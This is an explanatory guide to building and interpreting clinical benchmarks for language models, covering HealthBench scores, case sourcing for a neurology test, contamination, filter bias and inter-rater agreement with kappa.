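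HealthBench is the best known of the broad benchmarks that use free text. OpenAI built it with 262 doctors from 60 countries, and it contains 5,000 health conversations. The model being tested writes the next reply, and GPT-4.1 grades it against a rubric written by doctors. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which compares HealthBench with a Chinese benchmark, reports that the rubrics contain 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation, and that a language model generated most of the conversations.

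The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* describes HealthBench's conversations as covering 26 specialties, but National Law Review's *HealthBench* gives 26 as the number of specialties among the doctors, as does OpenAI. The doctors' backgrounds don't guarantee that the conversations are spread evenly across specialties, or even that each specialty has any, so dividing the 5,000 conversations by 26 to get about 192 per specialty isn't a reliable estimate. HealthBench groups its conversations into seven themes, such as emergencies and global health, so a neurologist would have to sort them again by specialty. The keyword search for dementia found only 46 conversations.

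OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) gives four models' scores on HealthBench, its variants HealthBench Hard and HealthBench Consensus, and HealthBench Professional. Hard is a selection of difficult conversations, Consensus uses only criteria on which several doctors agreed, and Professional is a newer set for doctors' own questions.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Sol |
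|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 49.6 | 51.4 | 53.3 | 55.0 |
| HealthBench Hard | 20.2 | 22.9 | 28.7 | 31.4 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 94.6 | 94.7 | 94.8 | 95.5 |
| HealthBench Professional | 32.9 | 38.4 | 44.1 | 54.0 |

These scores include a correction for length, since a longer answer has more chances to satisfy a criterion. The correction leaves the score of a 2,000-character answer unchanged. On HealthBench, it subtracts 2.99 points for every 500 characters above that length and adds points at the same rate for shorter answers. GPT-5.6 Sol's answers averaged 1,514 characters, so its score rose from 52.1 to 55.0. That increase is larger than the difference between GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant, so corrected scores should not be compared with uncorrected ones.

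The table also supports the decision to drop HealthBench. The four HealthBench scores are within 5.4 points of each other and the HealthBench Consensus scores barely differ, while the HealthBench Professional scores span 21.1 points.

OpenAI reported at HealthBench's launch that its latest models outperformed doctors. In a later, more direct comparison, doctors wrote replies to representative health conversations with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. Another panel of doctors then rated a total of 3,500 replies from the doctors and the models. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.5 Instant received higher ratings than the doctors on every criterion, including accuracy and completeness. This is good evidence of how the models handle everyday health questions, but much weaker evidence of how they would handle questions about a patient whom a family doctor has already referred to a specialist.

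### HealthBench Professional

HealthBench Professional is closer to specialist work. Its 525 conversations were chosen from 15,079 in which doctors asked a model for help with their own work. At least three doctors reviewed each one, according to OpenMFM's summary of the benchmark, *HealthBench Professional* (2026). About a third come from doctors trying to make the model fail, and the selection over-represents the hardest conversations by a factor of about 3.5.

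For comparison, OpenAI gave each task to a doctor from a relevant specialty, who had unlimited time and internet access but no AI. The doctors scored 43.7. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* lists GPT-5.4 at 48.1, and at 59.0 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, a version of the chatbot for health professionals. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47.0 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 43.8. OpenMFM's summary splits some of these results by type of work.

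| Type of work | Conversations | Doctors | GPT-5.4 | ChatGPT for Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on diagnosis and treatment | 256 | 42.7 | about 51 | 51.0 |
| Writing and documentation | 142 | 32.1 | 34.6 | 64.1 |
| Medical research | 78 | 56.3 | 58.1 | 67.0 |

The first row is the relevant one for a department interested in diagnosis. On those tasks, the models scored about 8 points higher than the doctors, and ChatGPT for Clinicians did no better than plain GPT-5.4. Its 11-point overall lead over GPT-5.4 came from the other tasks, especially writing.

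The doctors' 43.7 is a share of rubric points, as on HealthBench, rather than of cases solved. Here, points are also deducted for harmful advice and excessive length. The comparison with doctors could be unfair in either direction. OpenAI judged difficulty by how its own models performed, so choosing difficult conversations probably lowered the models' scores more than the doctors'. But the automatic grader is GPT-5.4, which may give higher scores to answers written in its own style.

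Sources disagree about how many specialties the 525 conversations cover. OpenMFM gives 28. Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026) tested their company's diagnostic system on the full set, and their paper, *MDIA*, gives 21, 26 and 28 in different places. The most likely figure is 28, which the paper uses when discussing its own results by specialty. The 26 matches the number of specialties in OpenAI's network of doctors, and the 21 matches the number in PhysicianBench, another benchmark the paper cites.

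The 28 specialties average about 19 conversations each. The ten largest account for 57.7% of the conversations, or about 30 each, while the other 18 average about 12. Only 256 conversations ask for advice on diagnosis or treatment, an average of nine per specialty. Even if the true number of specialties were 21, the average would rise only to 25 conversations per specialty, 12 of them asking for such advice.

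Results for single specialties are correspondingly unstable. An early version of the system tested by Cruz and Rey-Blanco scored 74.3 in nephrology, the treatment of kidney disease, and 24.3 in ophthalmology. In *InclusionMed*, which breaks down results by body system, ten leading models also did best on the urinary system. But the sensory system, which includes the eyes, had the fourth-highest median of 14 categories. The low ophthalmology score may reflect a weakness of the system Cruz and Rey-Blanco tested, or a few unusually hard conversations.

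Neurology is probably better represented than most specialties. The five benchmarks that the InclusionMed Collaboration used, including HealthBench Professional, contain 1,034 tasks, and 189 of these concern the nervous system, more than any other body system. On the nervous-system tasks in HealthBench Professional, the ten models scored between 42.1 (Qwen3.8 Max) and 67.9 (GPT-6.1 Sol). A difference of that size can help a neurology department draw up a shortlist, but it doesn't show whether a model is good at localisation, because the category mixes diagnosis with treatment, paperwork and research.

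Anyone who runs HealthBench Professional should also check that the model receives each conversation in full. In 115 of the 525 conversations, the doctor asks a follow-up question, but a widely used test script sends the model only the last message. The model might then receive "now give me a table" with nothing to indicate the subject. When Cruz and Rey-Blanco sent the full conversations instead, their system's score rose from 52.2 to 58.5.

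### Are specialty benchmarks still missing?

As of late 2026, many clinical specialties have their own benchmarks, including neurology, cardiology, ophthalmology, psychiatry and spine surgery, as do narrower areas such as dementia. Broad benchmarks have not made these tests redundant. In September 2026, OpenAI itself released a separate test for mental health, built with more than 80 licensed experts. According to *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), most earlier tests in the area concentrated on emergencies and used broad, predefined criteria. A paper that now claims a major specialty has no benchmarks has probably missed earlier work.

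Free-text questions have become common in broad benchmarks, but many specialty tests still consist of multiple-choice questions, which are much easier to score. Zhao and colleagues left free-text questions out of their dementia set because they did not trust the available methods of scoring the answers. Long exchanges are uncommon. Of the 388 benchmarks in *InclusionMed*, 79 involve more than one round of conversation.

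Tests based on real patient records are even scarcer, especially those that draw on several hospitals. Privacy rules make records hard to share, and published cases are an imperfect substitute. The InclusionMed Collaboration's diagnostic benchmark, for example, uses 312 published case reports, all from Massachusetts General Hospital. A test with cases from only one hospital can't show whether a model would do worse where doctors write shorter notes or order different scans. HealthBench Professional leaves out work inside hospital record systems. PhysicianBench includes it, but its 100 cases cover 21 specialties, an average of fewer than five each.

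Of the gaps in coverage, language has the clearest figures. English appears in 88% of the 388 benchmarks, while the percentages in *InclusionMed* work out to about 69 that include Chinese and 15 that include Spanish. Chinese now has substantial free-text tests, such as *ClinConsensus*, which has 2,500 cases, 1,496 of them for health professionals. Most other languages have very little. Only 29 of the 1,034 tasks in the five selected benchmarks are in Portuguese, and these are spread across all of medicine, so a neurologist in Lisbon or São Paulo who wants to test a model on local referral letters will almost certainly have to collect the cases.

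## Choosing the tasks and finding the cases

A department that finds no suitable test has to build one. It has to choose which task the test stands for and then find cases that represent that task. Much of what the test's scores mean depends on these choices. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2025) makes them the first of five phases in a medical benchmark's life, but many teams give this phase little attention. Only about half of the articles in the review *Measuring what Matters* discussed the validity of their benchmark.

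### Specifying the test

Suppose the department wants help with referral letters like the one about the 52-year-old teacher. "Good at neurology" is too vague to guide the choice of cases, so the team starts by answering five questions.

| Question | Answer for this test | What it means for the cases |
|---|---|---|
| Who will use the model? | A neurologist who sorts new referrals | Answers may use specialist terms |
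| At what moment? | On the day the letter arrives | Cases leave out everything learned later |
| With what information? | The letter and any attached results | The original wording stays, including irrelevant facts |
| To produce what? | The likely site of the damage, a ranked differential diagnosis, the next test and how soon to see the patient | The model answers in free text |
| Which errors do harm? | Leaving an emergency on the waiting list, ordering a test that wrongly reassures, marking everyone urgent | The set needs emergencies, misleading letters and harmless complaints |

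The last row lists both missed emergencies and non-urgent letters marked urgent, because if only missed emergencies counted, a model could get full marks by marking every letter urgent. The clinic would still not know which patients to see first.

*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) offers a similar form called a BenchmarkCard. The benchmark's designers use one half to state who wrote the cases, whether each case contains all the information needed, and whether the model's answer counts as the final decision. A hospital that wants to use the model uses the other half to state which of these assumptions hold on its wards. In the worked example, the benchmark consists of licensing-exam questions and the users are hospital clinicians, so the assumption of complete information fails.

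How much an error matters depends partly on whether the model's answer is final. If a neurologist also reads every letter, a model that omits B12 deficiency does little harm. If the model sorts letters that nobody else will read for a month, the same omission could let a treatable disease progress.

### A plan for 200 neurology cases

The following invented plan shows the choices involved. In 100 of the cases, the model has to say where the damage probably is and rank the possible causes. In 60 it chooses the next test, and in 40 it decides how soon someone must see the patient. Each task includes cases from every disease group. A disease is "rare" if it affects fewer than one person in 2,000.

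| Disease group | Cases | Same day | Within weeks | Routine | Rare disease | Too little information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke and other vascular disease | 30 | 16 | 10 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Epilepsy and blackouts | 30 | 5 | 15 | 10 | 4 | 8 |
| Headache and facial pain | 30 | 6 | 8 | 16 | 4 | 6 |
| Spinal cord and nerve roots | 25 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Nerves and muscles | 25 | 5 | 12 | 8 | 10 | 5 |
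| Inflammation and infection | 25 | 8 | 13 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Movement disorders | 20 | 0 | 6 | 14 | 4 | 3 |
| Dementia | 15 | 0 | 6 | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **200** | **50** | **80** | **70** | **40** | **40** |

The plan sets the total number of cases for each category but not for most combinations of categories. Eight disease groups, three levels of urgency, three tasks and a split between rare and common diseases make 144 combinations, so the average combination would have fewer than two cases. The department can report a score for emergencies, or a rough one for headache, but not for rare spinal cord emergencies.

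A quarter of the cases are emergencies, a far higher share than a clinic receives by letter. If 2% of real referrals needed attention the same day, a representative sample of 200 would contain about four, too few to measure reliably how well a model handles them. But including more emergencies distorts the overall score. A model that handles 90% of ordinary letters and 60% of emergencies correctly would score 82.5% on this test and 89.4% on the clinic's real mix. The team should publish the two scores separately so that other clinics can weight them to match their own referrals.

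In 40 cases, the letter doesn't contain enough information to reach a diagnosis, but there is still a right answer. For the teacher, it is to see her urgently and find out what the letter left out. For half of these 40 letters, the set also includes a version in which the family doctor has supplied the missing facts. A good model should give a diagnosis only for the complete version. A model that always asks for more information would do well on the 40 cases and badly on the other 160.

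Difficulty also needs to be balanced across specialties, or harder cases will be mistaken for a model's weakness in one specialty. *ClinConsensus* labels each of its 2,500 Chinese cases by task, specialty, difficulty and type of user. Neurology and psychiatry together have 254 cases, and the published percentages imply that about 173 of these (68%) are in the hardest of three tiers, compared with 32% of the whole set. GPT-5.2 scored lowest in this group, at 28.4%, compared with 35.4% in its best group. But the average score across models fell from 28.5% on the easy tier to 18.0% on the hard one, so the mix of difficulty could account for the whole gap.

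### Where the cases can come from

Each source has a different main drawback.

| Source | Main cost | Legal obstacle | Exposure to training | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist exams | Low | The exam board's copyright | High for published questions | Facts already selected, and always an answer |
| Published case reports | Checking by doctors | The journal's licence | High, rising with age | Unusual patients, described by someone who knew the outcome |
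| Hospital records | Approval, removing identities, secure computers | Patients' privacy | Low | One hospital's patients and habits |
| Cases written by specialists | Many hours per case | Few | Low until publication | Tidy patients who fit the author's idea of the disease |
| Generated items | Low, before checking | Copyright in the source texts | Low for the wording, high for the facts | Faulty answers, and clues to the right option |

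Reusing public questions is the quickest way to build a large set. *MeDxAgent* (2026) pooled 4,421 diagnostic cases from five public datasets, including 1,498 from MedQA. Of the pooled cases, 9.7% are in neurology. The paper blanked out every explicit mention of the diagnosis in the case descriptions so that a model couldn't copy the answer from the text, though a model could still remember it from training.

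#### Case reports

Doctors publish case reports about individual patients, usually because something about the case was unexpected. *LiveClin* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses reports from the first half of 2025. The team used OpenAI's o3 to turn each report into a series of ten-option multiple-choice questions that follow the patient from first visit to later treatment. After 239 physicians checked the results, the team picked about 20 cases from each of 72 disease clusters, favouring a variety of diseases within each, for a total of 1,407 cases.

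Wang and colleagues also compared the cost of writing questions by hand with that of an automated process. For 100 reports, physicians needed 189 hours and cost $4,534, while the automated process cost $244. But the $244 excludes the physicians who checked the questions afterwards. They cost $42,304 for 1,869 question sets, or about $2,260 per 100, so most of the money still went to doctors. Using o3 also created a conflict, because it wrote, criticised and screened the questions and was then one of the two best models on the test.

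Rare diseases are over-represented in case reports, so Wang and colleagues checked whether this affects models' accuracy. Clinicians marked each case as rare or common, and most models' accuracy differed by less than five points between the two groups. GPT-5 and o3 did better on the rare cases. These results are reassuring about rare diseases, but less so about unusual patients, because journals seldom publish a case of a common disease unless the patient was unusual in some other way.

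Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Cases Get Rare*, looked for unusual cases because their benchmark tests situations that guidelines don't cover. They kept reports published after 2022 with at most three citations, reasoning that guidelines may since have incorporated heavily cited cases. They used GPT-5.2 to screen 1,500 of these reports, discard those that only applied standard procedures to a rare disease, and write questions from the rest. Eight physicians then kept the 639 questions that they rated realistic and correctly answered. Only 17 of these are in neurology, and the reviewers were internists and paediatricians. A neurology department could use the same method but would need its own reviewers.

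#### Hospital records

Real referral letters come closest to the planned task, but they are the hardest cases to share. *Neural Signals Generate Clinical Notes in the Wild* (2026) used recordings of brain activity from a Harvard database. Access required training, credentials and a signed data use agreement. The study ran only locally hosted models and released its code but none of the clinical data. A department working under similar rules could not send its letters to a commercial model without a separate agreement, though commercial models may be the ones it most wants to test.

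Removing names and dates is only part of making records anonymous. For *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026), trained annotators marked identifying passages in 100 notes from a children's hospital in Texas. They found 5,322 passages, an average of about 55 in each note that had any. Some point to a patient only if the reader knows the hospital, such as the local name of a ward or programme, and standard software can miss these. Someone who works at the hospital should therefore read every letter before it is shared outside.

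Records also reflect local habits. All the nerve and muscle studies in *Where to Decompose* (2026) came from one institution and were in one language, so a high score might not carry over to a laboratory that words its reports differently. The model also received neither the patients' symptoms nor the examination findings. Testing on letters from three or four hospitals would show whether a model's score depends on the hospital. Invented records, such as the physician-validated set in *Synthetic Hospital* (2026), avoid the privacy problem, but the patients can only be as varied as the process that produced them.

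#### Cases written by specialists

*ClinConsensus* reports the time and money spent on expert writing in unusual detail. Its 141 physicians spent 8–16 hours on each case, including the scoring criteria, and others spent 2–4 hours checking it. At those rates, the 200-case neurology test would take around 3,000 physician-hours. The project cost roughly RMB 1.6 million, or only RMB 40–46 an hour, and few departments elsewhere could get the work done at that rate. At the $24 an hour that Wang and colleagues paid their reviewers, 3,000 hours would cost $72,000.

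A small team can save money by relying on one author, but this risks errors in the answer keys. One general practitioner wrote every key in *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of Australian clinical policy. One key was wrong, and another relied on a 2017 source that a 2020 guideline had replaced. Two wrong keys among the answers marked correct for the leading model would have changed the verdict.

A mixture of sources makes sense for the neurology plan. Around 120 cases could come from real referral letters to several hospitals, which will supply most of the incomplete cases. Emergencies seldom arrive by letter, so specialists could write 40 emergency cases based on patients they have treated. The remaining 40, mainly rare diseases, could come from recent case reports, which the team should rewrite as referral letters with distracting details and omissions. Otherwise the rare cases would also be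 the tidiest, and a model might appear good at rare diseases because it handles journal-style writing well.

### Collecting by date

A model cannot have memorised a case first published after its training cut-off, the date its training data ends. A simple safeguard is therefore to record when each case was published and score the model on those published after the cut-off.

*LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) takes its cases from four online medical communities, two in English and two in Chinese. Software gathers discussions every week and drops any it has already collected. It keeps only text-only discussions from January 2023 or later that mention a term from a standard medical classification and include a reply from a verified physician. One language model then extracts the patient's story, the question and the physician's advice. A second checks the advice against guidelines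 and research papers, and the case is removed if there is a single contradiction. Finally, the first model checks that every detail appears in the original discussion. This produced 2,756 cases in 38 specialties.

The discussions belong to the people and websites that published them. Yan and colleagues rely on the American fair-use rule, collect only what is visible without logging in, and use the cases only for academic purposes. A company, or a hospital in another country, cannot assume the same defence applies.

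They tested 38 models and compared each model's score on all cases with its score on cases from after its cut-off. Where the developer hadn't disclosed a cut-off, they used the release date. 32 of the 38 models scored lower on the later cases, and the largest drop was 3.99 percentage points, for Kimi-K2. They also ran six models on cases from January 2026, with and without medical texts retrieved for the model to consult.

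| Model | All cases | January 2026 cases | January 2026 cases, with retrieved texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 39.2% | 36.8% | 37.2% |
| Grok 4.1 | 28.3% | 24.2% | 27.4% |
| Baichuan M3 | 25.6% | 24.5% | 25.2% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 25.0% | 23.2% | 24.2% |
| GLM-4.5 | 22.5% | 16.2% | 20.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 15.5% | 8.7% | 15.5% |

Yan and colleagues attribute the drops to memorised cases and outdated medical knowledge. Either could contribute, but the later cases may also be harder, and the comparison can't separate these explanations. The retrieved texts raised every model's score on the January cases, but this doesn't settle the question, because they might have raised scores on older cases just as much and the table doesn't include that test.

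Comparison with a model that has a later training cut-off can help separate the effects of memory and outdated knowledge from differences in case difficulty. For example, one model might score 50% on cases from before its cut-off and 40% on later cases. A second model, whose training ended after the newest case, might score 60% and 54% on the same two groups. The second model had the same chance to see both groups, so its 6-point fall suggests that the later cases are harder. The other 4 points of the first model's 10-point fall would then come from memory and outdated knowledge. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) applies this method to programming problems and also checks for gaps at dates where none should appear. DeepSeek-V3 had its largest gaps at April and May 2024, before its July 2024 cut-off, so the researchers did not claim a leak at the cut-off.

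*LiveClin* shows a larger drop. GPT-5 solved up to 45.0% of cases from before its cut-off, and nearly 10 percentage points fewer of those from after it. Part of the difference from *LiveMedBench* may come from the scoring, because *LiveClin* counts a case as solved only if the model answers every question about it correctly. Wang and colleagues also keep a private monthly set to catch developers who train for the test. In July 2025, all nine models scored 1.3 or 1.4 points above their results for the first half of the year, and in August all nine scored 1.2–1.4 points below them. These changes are oddly uniform, since different cases would normally affect different models by different amounts, so they are weak evidence that the safeguard works.

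Only the cases in *LiveMedBench* that are later than a given model's cut-off are contamination-free, though the subtitle applies the term to the whole benchmark. Discussions from 2023 were public long before most of the 38 models finished training. The benchmark also needs new cases to stay protected as newer models are released. *Are We Grading Properly?* (September 2026) still used a version with 2,756 cases and 16,702 scoring criteria, the same as in the original paper, and newer models may have trained on all of those cases. Keeping a set up to date is expensive. Wang and colleagues estimate that each half-yearly replacement of their set costs about $53,500.

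### Holding cases back and removing duplicates

Hospital letters and newly written cases can stay private. Before running any model, the neurology team could draw 40 of its 200 cases at random, with some from each disease group, publish them as examples, and keep the other 160 on its own computers. Because the split is random, the two sets should be about equally hard. If a later model does much better on the public cases, it was probably trained on them.

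Comparing a model's scores on public and withheld cases does not show whether it has seen the public ones if those are the easiest. *ClinConsensus* publishes all 900 cases in its easy tier and gives researchers the rest on request, so a model should score higher on the public cases even if it has never seen them. The release leaves out the reference answers but includes 30 scoring criteria per case, which reveal much of what a good answer contains.

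*AusClinBench* suggests two further precautions. The first is to put a canary string, a unique piece of random text, in the public files. Developers can search for it and remove the files from their training data, and a model that can complete the string has almost certainly trained on them. The second is to publish a hash of the private file, a short code calculated from the file's contents that changes if even one letter changes. Anyone who later receives the private cases can use the hash to confirm that the team hasn't altered them since it was published.

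Keeping test cases private gives only limited protection against contamination. Every test of a commercial model sends the private cases to the company that runs it, so the contract should forbid training on them. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) distinguishes at least five kinds of contamination and finds that a private set deals with only one. Another kind arises during the test itself, when a model with web access, for example, might find the case report that a question came from. No certificate issued when the benchmark came out can rule this out. Lee and colleagues' results show how much it could matter. In their questions, the patient's age and other details differ from the published report. GPT-5.2 answered 56% of them correctly unaided, and up to about 82% when it could consult reports retrieved from a collection that included the originals.

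The phrase "held out" can also mislead. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) used 300 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, adjusting its automatic grader on 110 and holding out the other 190 for the final results. Those 190 weren't used to adjust the grader, but the models may well have been trained on all 300.

A patient who appears twice in the set counts twice, and a private case is no longer private if a duplicate of it is public. To find duplicates, the team should first compare the texts after removing differences in spacing and capital letters, then look for pairs with nearly identical wording. The third step is to compare meaning, using software that turns each text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists. Someone then reads the closest pairs. These checks matter most when sets are pooled. CRAFT-MD took most of its vignettes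 from MedQA, so a team that combined the two would count many patients twice. In the neurology plan, the 20 deliberate twins must stay on the same side of the split between public and private, as must several letters about one patient.

### Generating questions automatically

Language models can write questions far faster than specialists can. For *MS-Exam-Gen*, Basit, Hanif and Shafique (2026) built 3,058 multiple-choice questions about MRI scans in multiple sclerosis, a disease in which the immune system damages the brain and spinal cord. The questions cover diagnostic criteria, scanning protocols and diseases that look similar, but they contain no scans, so the set is in effect an exam on a very narrow subject.

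Software first cuts 66 guidelines, reviews and teaching texts into 4,289 overlapping passages of about 1,200 characters. GPT-5 mini drafts a syllabus of 16 topics and 53 subtopics from a selection of these passages. For each subtopic, the software retrieves relevant passages, usually three, and GPT-5 mini writes a question with four options, an answer, an explanation and the supporting evidence. Some questions combine passages from several sources.

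Each question then goes through a series of checks. The first confirms that it has exactly four options and one marked answer. Others flag duplicates, explanations that contradict the answer, and phrases that refer to a passage the reader cannot see. For harder questions, another check compares the options' lengths, since question writers tend to make the right answer the longest and most carefully worded. Finally, GPT-5 mini checks the question against its source text to determine whether the evidence supports the marked answer and no other.

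The check on length and the related checks flagged 1,217 of the 1,293 questions in an earlier pool of harder questions, so Basit and colleagues replaced the pool. They also trained a simple statistical program, with no medical knowledge, to pick answers using features such as option length. It was right 65.7% of the time on the old questions and 36.4% on the new ones, where guessing would give 25%.

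The repair itself may have created part of the remaining clue. The correct answer was the single longest option in 68.1% of the old questions but in only 6.6% of the new ones, so someone who always ruled out the longest option and guessed among the rest could answer up to 31% of the new questions correctly.

GPT-5 mini's check of its own questions rejected few of them. It accepted 1,935 of 1,950 in one batch and 1,766 of 1,800 in another, as one would expect from a model marking its own work. No specialist reviewed the final set, and some of the marked answers may be wrong. On 55 questions, five strong models from different developers all chose the same option, which differed from the marked answer. Some of these may be shared mistakes by the models. Others could reflect the sources, which include both the 2017 criteria for diagnosing multiple sclerosis and their 2024 revision. If a question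 is based on the older criteria, an answer that follows the newer ones could be marked wrong.

Basit and colleagues sensibly present their questions as candidates for expert review. They left GPT-5 mini out of the main comparison because it had written the questions. The other twelve models scored between 46.9% and 89.7%, but most were small or inexpensive, so today's leading models might score too close together to tell apart. For the neurology plan, generated questions could provide a cheap check of basic knowledge before the 200 letters. Specialists could then start by examining the answers on which strong models disagree.

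### Discarding the cases that models solve

A new test sometimes turns out to be too easy, and its developers can make it harder by running a few models and dropping the cases those models get right. *ClinConsensus* removed cases on which the combined score of DeepSeek V3, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro exceeded 50%. Scores on the remaining cases are lower, which leaves room for improvement, but they are no longer a fair way to compare models.

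Suppose models A and B each solve 60 of 100 cases. Both solve the same 40, each solves another 20 alone, and neither solves the last 20. If the team discards every case that A solved, 40 remain. A has solved none of these and B has solved 20, so B appears to lead by 50 percentage points, although the two models are equally good.

In practice, teams usually let a panel of models vote, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, proved that a model's own vote cannot raise its score on the remaining cases if the same answers are used for voting and scoring. The model's vote matters only when the rest of the panel is evenly split, and then it keeps the case if the model failed it and removes the case if the model solved it.

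Li measured the penalty by simulating panels on stored results. With eight voters, a panel member lost 4.07 points on programming tasks and 6.48 on general-knowledge exam questions. With 96 voters, the loss on programming tasks was 0.39 points. Li's figures for panels of four imply a loss of 8–10 points, larger than many of the gaps between leading models.

Leaving the voters out of the final ranking only partly solves the problem, because related models tend to fail on the same cases. When half of Li's eight-model panel came from one family, that family's other models lost about 0.66 points. An earlier study, *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021), raised the same concern about models built on a common base. *ClinConsensus* ranked GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, all successors of its three filter models. GPT-5.2 still came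 first, so its lead may be slightly understated. However, Li studied no clinical cases, so the size of the effect on them is unknown.

Filtering out cases that models solve also raises the share of cases with wrong reference answers. Suppose that 20 of 400 draft cases have a wrong reference answer. Models will usually be marked wrong on these, so if the filter removes 200 cases that models solved, nearly all 20 faulty ones remain, and the error rate rises from 5% to about 10%. After filtering, specialists should recheck every remaining case. *ClinConsensus* audited about 20%.

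Very hard question sets can also fail to separate the weaker models. Li looked at the general-knowledge questions that remained after one such filter and a later review. On these, 31 models that had scored below 40% on the full set all scored between 24% and 28%. Guessing gives 25%, so their order on these questions is mostly luck.

Keeping the solved cases and labeling them is usually better than removing them. Basit and colleagues recorded how many of their twelve models missed each question, so a reader can look at the difficult quarter without losing the rest. If a team filters out solved cases, Li recommends naming the models on the panel and their model families, stating the voting rule, and reporting those models separately from the others. In the neurology plan, specialists could rate each case's difficulty before any model has answered it. Easy cases would then stay in the set, including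 easy emergencies, where the clinic would learn more from a single failure than from another miss on a rare disease.

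## Writing reference answers and scoring free text

The neurology team now has 200 cases but no reference answers to compare a model's replies with. Specialists have to agree on an answer for each case, and the team needs a way to score replies that may be right in many wordings. Specialists disagree about both the answers and the scoring, so the team has to measure that disagreement as part of building the test.

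### Writing the answers independently

The specialists should write their reference answers from the same letter the model receives. If a later scan showed that the 52-year-old teacher had a metastasis, the reference answer couldn't require a model to name one, because nothing in her letter points to cancer. It could require the model to suspect the spinal cord, ask about earlier illnesses and see her urgently. Clues look obvious to someone who knows the outcome, so the specialists should learn it only after writing their answers.

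Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, had pairs of senior specialists write reference answers for 300 patients at a public hospital in Johannesburg. The specialists in each pair read the record separately, then met to agree on a diagnosis, a differential diagnosis and the reasoning behind them. They assessed the ward doctors' diagnosis and scored one model's answer from 1 to 5 only after they had agreed. This order is worth copying because a reader who has just seen a fluent answer may struggle to think of a different one. The panels cost about $40 per case, or about $8,000 for 200 cases, but specialists' time is more expensive in many other countries.

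### Measuring agreement with kappa

Agreement between two paragraphs of free text is hard to measure, so the team compares one decision at a time. Suppose two neurologists, A and B, sort 100 letters into those that need a same-day appointment and those that can wait.

| | B: same day | B: can wait | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: same day** | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| **A: can wait** | 5 | 65 | 70 |
| **Total** | 25 | 75 | 100 |

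They agree on 85 letters, so the observed agreement, p_o, is 0.85. Some of this would happen by chance, because both neurologists put most letters in the same pile. If A chose "same day" at random for 30% of letters and B for 25%, both would choose it for 0.30 × 0.25 = 7.5% of letters, and both would choose "can wait" for 0.70 × 0.75 = 52.5%. The agreement expected by chance, p_e, is therefore 0.60. Kappa is the part of the remaining 0.40 that the neurologists achieved:

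κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.85 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.625

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. By a common convention, values from 0.41 to 0.60 are called "moderate" and those from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". For ratings on a scale, such as 1 to 5, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which counts a two-point disagreement four times as much as a one-point disagreement.

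Kappa can be close to zero even when two people almost always agree. Suppose the neurologists sort another 100 letters. A marks three as "same day", B marks three different ones, and they agree that the other 94 can wait. Observed agreement is 0.94, but chance agreement is 0.97 × 0.97 + 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.942, so kappa is −0.03. This value is a useful warning because the neurologists didn't agree on a single urgent letter, though people sometimes dismiss such values as a quirk of the formula.

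*JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapts 79 HealthBench conversations to Japan's health system. One specialist edited the scoring criteria for each conversation, and two other physicians independently checked them for oversights. Of the 1,020 criteria that two physicians checked, both approved 955 without changes. Their raw agreement was 93.7%, but kappa was near zero. Hisada and colleagues attribute the low kappa to how rarely the reviewers objected, and take the high agreement as a sign that the criteria were good. That is only partly convincing. The reviewers raised 68 objections to 65 criteria, so they can have objected to the same criterion only about three times. Either most of the objections were matters of taste, or each reviewer missed most of what the other noticed, in which case more faults probably remain.

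The physicians also judged whether models' answers met the criteria. They agreed on only 75.6% of 911 judgements. Kappa was still 0.51, because the answers met about half of the criteria and chance agreement was therefore about 50%.

Some researchers also report a version of kappa that always assumes 50% chance agreement, which simplifies to 2p_o − 1. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) reports it next to ordinary kappa. For the second set of 100 letters above, it would be 2 × 0.94 − 1 = 0.88, which hides that the neurologists never agreed that a letter was urgent. Publishing the whole table of counts is safest, because readers can then calculate any measure they want.

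### Settling disagreements

When two specialists disagree, a third can settle the disagreement by casting a deciding vote or leading a discussion. Philipp and colleagues used votes for MedQADE, a benchmark of 3,800 German medical questions. Physicians marked five models' answers to each question as correct or incorrect. For 3,600 questions, two physicians marked each answer, and a third marked all five if the first two had left any undecided.

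Of the 18,000 answers to those questions, 2,770 had no majority at first. The extra physician settled 2,537 of them but created 120 new ties on other answers. Philipp and colleagues left out the 374 of the benchmark's 19,000 answers that ended up with no agreed mark. Leaving out 2% is reasonable, but these answers are probably the hardest to judge, so automatic graders may look slightly better on the rest than they would on all 19,000.

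Voting keeps the opinions independent. Discussion is slower, and the more senior person may prevail, but it can bring up a detail that one specialist overlooked. Discussion is probably better for the neurology test, because a reference answer also needs reasons. The adjudicator should see both answers without the specialists' names, and the team should keep the original answers so it can report how often the specialists disagreed.

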